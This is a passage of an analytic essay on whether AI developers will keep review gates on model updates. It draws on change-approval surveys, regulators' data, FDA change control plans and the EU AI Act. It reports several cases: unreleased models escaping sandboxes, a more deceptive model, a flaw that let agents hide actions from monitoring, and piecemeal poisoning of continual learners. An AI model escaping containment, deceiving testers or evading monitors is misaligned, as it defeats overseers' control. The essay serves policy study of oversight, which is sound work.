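Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if a senior manager or an outside board had to approve significant changes. The researchers looked for evidence that such approval went with fewer failures, and found none. They did find support for the idea that it could do harm by slowing the process down, which leads teams to save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. The GPT-4o update fits this account, since OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked harmless alone.

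Earlier surveys gave similar results. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. They analysed four years of data and found that approval by outsiders slowed delivery and did not correlate with the failure rate. Octopus Deploy has a commercial interest in faster releases.

The survey is too weak to establish that outside approval slows releases without making them safer. If that is true, a firm loses nothing by removing the approval, and the prediction looks almost certain to come true. But the researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably leans towards teams that already believed in fast releases. Each person answered once, so nobody observed what happened when a firm added or removed a board. The researchers also note that organisations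 often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Some firms may therefore have had boards because their releases were failing, which would make the boards look useless or worse even if they helped.

The figure of 2.6 is also less damning than it seems, because the grouping depends on speed as well as failures. Any process that slows releases will push a team towards the lowest group, even if it makes every release safer.

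The survey also measured failure rates coarsely. Respondents chose from six bands, the lowest of which was 0% to 15%. *Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used firms' own records of over a million changes in 2019, of which only 1.6% caused an incident. A typical firm in that review would fall in DORA's lowest band with or without a board, so the survey would not show the effect of a board that halved its failures.

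The regulator's data do raise doubts about boards. The 23 firms in its main sample made nearly 68,000 major changes that year, and 3.8% of them caused incidents, more than twice the overall rate, despite extra scrutiny. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms they rejected none. If about 4% of major changes are going to fail, even a perfect board would approve 96%, so a high approval rate doesn't show that a board is useless. A board may also prevent failures without rejecting anything, because people prepare more carefully when they expect questions. But a board that rejects nothing all year will find it hard to convince a hurried manager that it is useful.

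The regulator's findings on speed are mixed. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, which agrees with DORA. Firms that did more of their development in the DevOps style, where the people who write software also run it and release it often, had slightly more failures, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Firms whose arrangements for governing change were more than a year old did better than those with newer ones, which is a reason not to keep rewriting the rules, whatever they are.

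### Rare and severe faults

Both studies mainly count failures, and a gate may exist to stop a kind of failure that hardly ever happens. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 releases a year, and 2% of them fail in ordinary ways at $10,000 each. One release in 10,000 has a severe fault that costs $100 million. The expected losses per year are

ordinary faults: 1,000 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $200,000

severe faults: 1,000 × 0.0001 × $100,000,000 = $10,000,000

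A gate that stopped only the severe faults would lower the failure rate from 2.01% to 2.00%. No survey could detect that difference, yet the gate would prevent 98% of the expected losses. In about nine years out of ten, the firm would have had no severe fault anyway, and its managers would see only the delay. Neither a correlation across firms nor one firm's experience over a few years can show what such a gate is worth.

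The worry seems realistic, given the British figures. Technology changes caused 7.4% of all incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of incidents that firms rated high-severity.

This means that DORA's finding doesn't justify removing a gate against dangerous behaviour in an AI model. But it also makes a firm likely to underestimate the right-hand side of the inequality, and so to remove the gate when it shouldn't. Gates against rare disasters are the easiest to give up, because a firm that does so will usually go years without a disaster.

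DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still advises firms to have a colleague review each change during development, run automated tests continuously, and identify high-risk changes early for more scrutiny. It warns that treating every change the same way leaves reviewers no time for the few that need close attention. An AI developer that followed this advice would keep its gate but do most of the review earlier. This would work only if someone could tell high-risk updates from harmless ones beforehand. Programmers can at least read which lines of code have changed, but reviewers of new weights have to infer the risk from the training data and from tests.

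### Less time for testing

The most direct evidence that competition weakens review at AI developers is an April 2025 Financial Times report, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release, but only days for o3, a later and more capable model. People involved described the tests as less thorough and short of resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change reckless and argued that more capable models needed more caution, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

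These accounts all repeat a single newspaper report, which relied on eight people, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes. The number of days is also an imperfect measure of how well a gate works. If automated tests can do in a week what used to take months, D falls while c stays the same, and nobody is worse off. Automation would explain the shorter schedule, but not why people who had done the testing complained that it had become less thorough.

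Competition among developers makes the change easy to understand. The frontier has recently risen about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that pace, it rises about 7.5 points while a developer holds back a finished model for six months, and about 0.3 points during a week of testing. The lead now typically lasts only weeks, so a model tested for six months would probably be behind its rivals when it came out.

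Anthropic had pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, a new version of its safety policy dropped the pledge in February 2026, and the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. The policy relies instead on what Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

The new condition closely matches the inequality. A developer with a long lead can stop, because v is small when no rival is close enough to take its customers. When rivals are level, v is large and the developer keeps going. One argument for continuing is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But rivals are also likely to be cutting their own reviews at that point, so the commitment lapses when people would most want to rely on it.

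A company may give up on pausing development but still review each update for a few days, which is a far less drastic step. In CodeBot's case, the fast rival made a three-day review unprofitable, but the one-day review was still worth $30,000 per update. Developers have also stopped work with rivals close behind, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026. Some customers would also rather have a stable model than a new one every few hours.

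## The case that gates will survive or be rebuilt

Some researchers predict that developers will keep their review gates because without them they would no longer know exactly what they are selling. The clearest version is the guess in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that companies would sell fixed snapshots of an in-house learner as fast as they can test them. Only a few trusted partners working on difficult research problems would use the learner itself, and each new snapshot could take over its predecessor's work directly.

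Suppose thorough testing takes two weeks and each round starts when the last one ends. The approval delay D and the interval T are then both 14 days, so the public's snapshot is on average 14 + 14/2 = 21 days behind the learner. If the company cut testing to one day, the lag would fall to a day and a half. The prediction could therefore come true even if the gate were very short. Cursor's automated tests already fit into a five-hour cycle, and people who expect gates to vanish might see such a short gate as proof that they were right.

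### What a developer loses without a gate

One respondent to the 2026 survey of AI safety researchers thinks loss of control is the reason laboratories haven't deployed continual learning. A developer can't know what users will write, so it can't ultimately control how a model that learns from them will behave.

Some users will try to exploit this. A customer who fine-tunes a model today uploads all the training examples at once, so the developer's filters can check them together. According to the essay, an attacker could feed a continual learner one example at a time, which is much harder to detect. Batching lets the developer check the examples together again. If 500 accounts each correct CodeBot's refusals twice in a week, the 1,000 nearly identical corrections stand out in that week's batch, even though no single conversation looks odd.

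The essay also suggests two lighter checks for models that learn in use. Before redeploying the model each day, a developer could give it a little character training to reinforce the desired values and manner. Or the developer could use a learning method that updates the model on an output only after a monitoring program has approved that output. According to the essay, there is no strong reason why the second method should reduce capability much, but the essay reports no experiment.

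Developers release fixed snapshots, but that doesn't test the prediction, because they would do the same if they had no good way for a model to learn in use. Cursor is better evidence, because it has a working method and still tests every version. But it is only one company, and its tests take little time, so it gives up little by keeping them.

### Customers who want the model to stay the same

Many customers pay for a model that doesn't change. OpenAI has let developers choose between a general name such as gpt-4o, which the company can point to a newer version, and a dated one such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which stays the same until the company retires it. Anthropic has offered dated versions too. A firm that has spent weeks testing its software with one version can pin that version, which means using it until the firm has tested the next one.

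A change to a model can break a customer's product even if most people would call the change neutral. In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Critics replied that the code itself had not become so much worse. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers' test did not remove them. But a customer's software that ran the answers directly would still have stopped working.

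The models in that study are long out of date, but the problem has spread to more serious uses. In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) describe a hypothetical service that sorts patients by urgency using another company's language model. When that company retrains the model, the service starts to rank patients differently, although nobody at the clinic has changed it. Khan and Saeed recommend that the clinic's supplier retest the service against its earlier results, keep the ability to return to the last validated version, and have a contract that requires notice of changes. A supplier can do little of this if the underlying model changes every few hours.

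Even a carefully reviewed improvement to one AI system can cause problems in others that rely on it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, describes a hypothetical hospital with four linked AI systems. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker then retrains it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The other two now receive scores in a range that their makers never tested, so the alarms may get worse although nobody has changed the alarm system. The hospital would want time to test all four systems together, which takes longer than testing only the one that changed.

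Users have asked for stability too. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

That figure makes the protesters look like a small minority, though by then people had to pay for GPT-4o and select it themselves. The episode is also hard to use as evidence for review gates. GPT-5 was an ordinary release, developed and tested in private, and it upset people because so much changed at once. A model that changed slightly every day might have reached the same point with fewer complaints. The protesters wanted to choose their version, and a developer can offer that choice whether its newest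 version is an hour or ten weeks old.

### Learning about a user without changing the model

Users who want a model to adapt to them often also want it to stay the same in other ways. An accountant may want an assistant to remember that a client closes its books in March, and also to calculate depreciation as it did last week. Notes about the client can meet the first need, and pinned weights can meet the second.

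Demand for personal learning is therefore weaker evidence against gates than it seems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's argument about user pressure has the same weakness, because memory and search can do much to adapt a model to its user and keep it current without changing its weights. That leaves demand for better general skill, and customers differ over how soon they want it. A programmer who reads every suggested edit can tolerate a model that changes daily, as Cursor's users do. A hospital can't check each answer this way, so it depends more on tests done beforehand.

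Pinning a model lets a customer postpone a change but not refuse it forever, because developers retire old versions. A pinned model with a growing memory can also still come to behave differently, as the agent in the database experiments did when it stopped checking its work.

### Approving a range of updates beforehand

In some fields the law already requires a gate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including software that reads scans or monitors a patient's vital signs. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA's system is built for devices that stay largely the same after approval, so a company that makes a significant change generally has to apply again. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) report in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that approval of AI-enabled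 devices sometimes takes more than a year.

If an approval takes a year and the company applies for the next update only after the last one is approved, the average staleness is a year and a half. Few AI products could stay competitive with that.

Congress changed the law in December 2022 so that a company can get some later changes approved in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

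- a description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests deal with those risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. If it departs significantly from the plan, it will probably need a new application. The FDA can also treat the device as illegal to sell, and may seize it or seek a court order. The agency's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

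With such a plan, a company that retrains every quarter and tests each update for two weeks has an average staleness of about 60 days (14 + 91/2), compared with 18 months in the earlier example. The regulator approves the testing method once, and the company then applies it to each update.

The makers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, have used one of these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The updated program had to reach the same preset targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test.

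Fixed targets also limit slow decline, which a gate like Cursor's can miss because it compares each version only with the one before. Under the Fibresolve plan, overall performance could not fall below the original targets, however many updates the company made.

The FDA's guidance covers both automatic software updates and updates that people approve. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A company has to say beforehand what will change, so a plan is better suited to a scanner that will learn to work with a new camera than to an assistant that may learn anything.

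### Why few companies have used the plans

Few companies have taken up the offer. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) authorised by the FDA between 2023 and 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

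The two counts are hard to reconcile. If both were complete, 2024 would account for 28 of the 43 plans and leave only 15 for the other two years, even though the FDA's final guidance, issued at the end of 2024, should have encouraged more plans. The researchers probably used different rules for what counted as an AI-enabled device or a plan. By either count, most companies did without a plan.

One possible reason for the low uptake of these plans is that device makers have little desire for frequent updates. According to *AEGIS*, companies generally lock their AI devices after authorisation, and the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 such devices by June 2026. Customers evidently buy software that doesn't learn in use. But companies may also find the plans hard to write, because they have to know what they will want to change before seeing how the device performs. Dabek and colleagues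 call the low uptake a missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has identified. We can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right.

For a general assistant, writing the plan would be the hardest part. CodeBot's developer could promise that every version will refuse at least 99% of requests for malware and solve as many programming tasks as the first, but it couldn't list every way the model might change. A plan for GPT-4o would probably have had no pass mark for flattery, since OpenAI's release tests had none.

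### The European rule on planned changes

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, which means an unplanned change that affects whether it meets the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

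The European Commission's *Article 43* contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the AI Act's preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time. The EU amended Article 43 in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, but Khan and Saeed, who wrote after the amendment, still describe the exception as part of the Act.

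A system may therefore learn from its users every hour without a new assessment, if it stays within limits that its provider set and assessed beforehand. CERRE notes that this lets providers choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broader one leaves more room for later updates but requires more evidence at the start.

According to Khan and Saeed, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. For medical systems, they would read the exception strictly and require a new assessment if retraining alters the clinical performance recorded in the documentation, so even a clear improvement could send the system back for review. CERRE wants regulators to publish criteria, examples and, where possible, numerical thresholds, so that companies know beforehand which updates they can make. Several CERRE members, including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, gave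 support or input to its report and would benefit from predictable rules. The report's author takes sole responsibility for its conclusions. Until the Commission's guidelines settle the matter, lawyers may disagree about whether a given update is routine or substantial.

The gate is also weaker than it sounds, because for most kinds of high-risk system outside regulated products, including those used in hiring and education, the provider does the assessment rather than an outside body. Companies also don't have to comply yet, as the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the deadline for these systems has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. We therefore can't yet tell from Europe whether the rule will hold when companies are in a hurry.

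General assistants mostly fall outside the rule. Later versions of a high-risk system can be compared with its first assessment, but CERRE observes that a general-purpose system usually has no such assessment. A company that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. It then has good reason to insist on a fixed version of the underlying model, because a new one might count as a substantial modification. The law could therefore increase demand for pinned models even though it doesn't require the assistant's developer to offer them.

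The Act could also make it harder to review a new version by trying it with real users. It exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE considers it unclear whether real-world testing includes common trials in which a developer sends some users' requests to a new version or gives selected business customers early access. If regulators treated these trials as full releases, developers would have a reason to skip them and rely on private tests alone.

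### What changes when everyone must wait

Unlike a voluntary gate, a legal one makes rivals wait too. In the invented example from the previous section, CodeBot's developer could run a three-day review or stop after the first day. Stopping early was worth $40,000 more per update if a rival released at once, but only $20,000 more if the rival was no faster. A law that everyone obeys would therefore halve the gain from cutting the review short, ignoring any customers the first developer to cut it might win from the other.

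But the law would still have to be enforced. The developer would cut the review whenever the expected penalty was below $20,000 per update, since the last two days cost it $40,000 in delay and save it only

0.05 × 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $20,000

in harm from bad updates. Yet each bad update also costs other people $3 million, so the same two days save everyone together

0.05 × 0.2 × $5,000,000 = $50,000

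which is more than the delay costs. A regulator would have good grounds to require the full three days, and the developer would have good grounds to resist. The result depends on the amounts chosen. If the last two days caught only a tenth of bad updates, they would save $25,000 altogether, and a law that required them would do more harm than good.

Medical devices are the closest real example. Device makers compete, and AI has advanced quickly, but none of them can lawfully gain an advantage by skipping the FDA. Most software has no such regulator. Neither American device law nor the European rule on high-risk systems requires a review of each update to a coding assistant sold to ordinary firms.

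### The pauses of 2026

Developers also stopped work in 2026 without a law requiring it. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

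Anthropic also slowed some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its defences, then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted 11 days at most.

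The company also dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its internal tests had found more deceptive than its predecessor.

Sceptics can rightly reply that the pauses are weak evidence about whether a company would review routine updates. The pauses followed embarrassing incidents and concerned training and major releases, and OpenAI lifted its own within weeks. After an escape, a developer's expected loss from carrying on, L in the earlier inequality, rises sharply because another incident could bring regulators and lawsuits. A company that stops under those conditions may still cut its tests when nothing has gone wrong for a year.

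The reply is weaker against the cancelled launch. OpenAI found the problem in internal tests before the public had the model, and gave up a release that was better at complex work while its rivals kept improving their models. The review gate worked as intended, but the cancellation came in the same month as the second escape, when the company was under unusual scrutiny, so it is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped the launch a year earlier.

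A short pause can still be a success, because a gate should open once the developer has fixed the fault. OpenAI made its restart depend on a test, but outsiders could not confirm the result. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

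The escapes also expose a gap in the prediction about snapshots. In both cases OpenAI had not released the model, so a gate before public release could not have prevented them. If companies keep their most capable learners in-house and sell only tested snapshots, the public gets the safer model, while the one that changes fastest runs inside the company with access to its computers. The Straits Times reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position needs gates before releases and between training runs, and OpenAI's September restart worked like a gate between runs.

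### Gates that return after a failure

OpenAI's response fits a pattern in which a public failure leads a company to build a check it had lacked. OpenAI had promised tests for flattery after it rolled back GPT-4o in 2025, and CrowdStrike added staged release to its fast channel after the 2024 outage.

How soon such a failure arrives depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a developer has no gate and updates its model every five hours, which makes 1,752 releases a year. If one update in twenty has an ordinary fault, the first will appear after about 100 hours on average, or four days, and the developer will soon want tests for it. If one in 10,000 has a severe fault, the average wait is

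10,000 / 1,752 = 5.7 years

With weekly updates, it would be about 192 years. The comparison assumes that a five-hour update is as risky as a weekly one, which is probably too pessimistic because the five-hour update changes less.

A company that builds gates only in response to failures will therefore tend to test well for common faults and poorly for rare disasters. It can do better by learning from other companies' accidents and from near misses. OpenAI did some of this when it had its agents attack their own sandbox, which exposed flaws before a model in training could use them.
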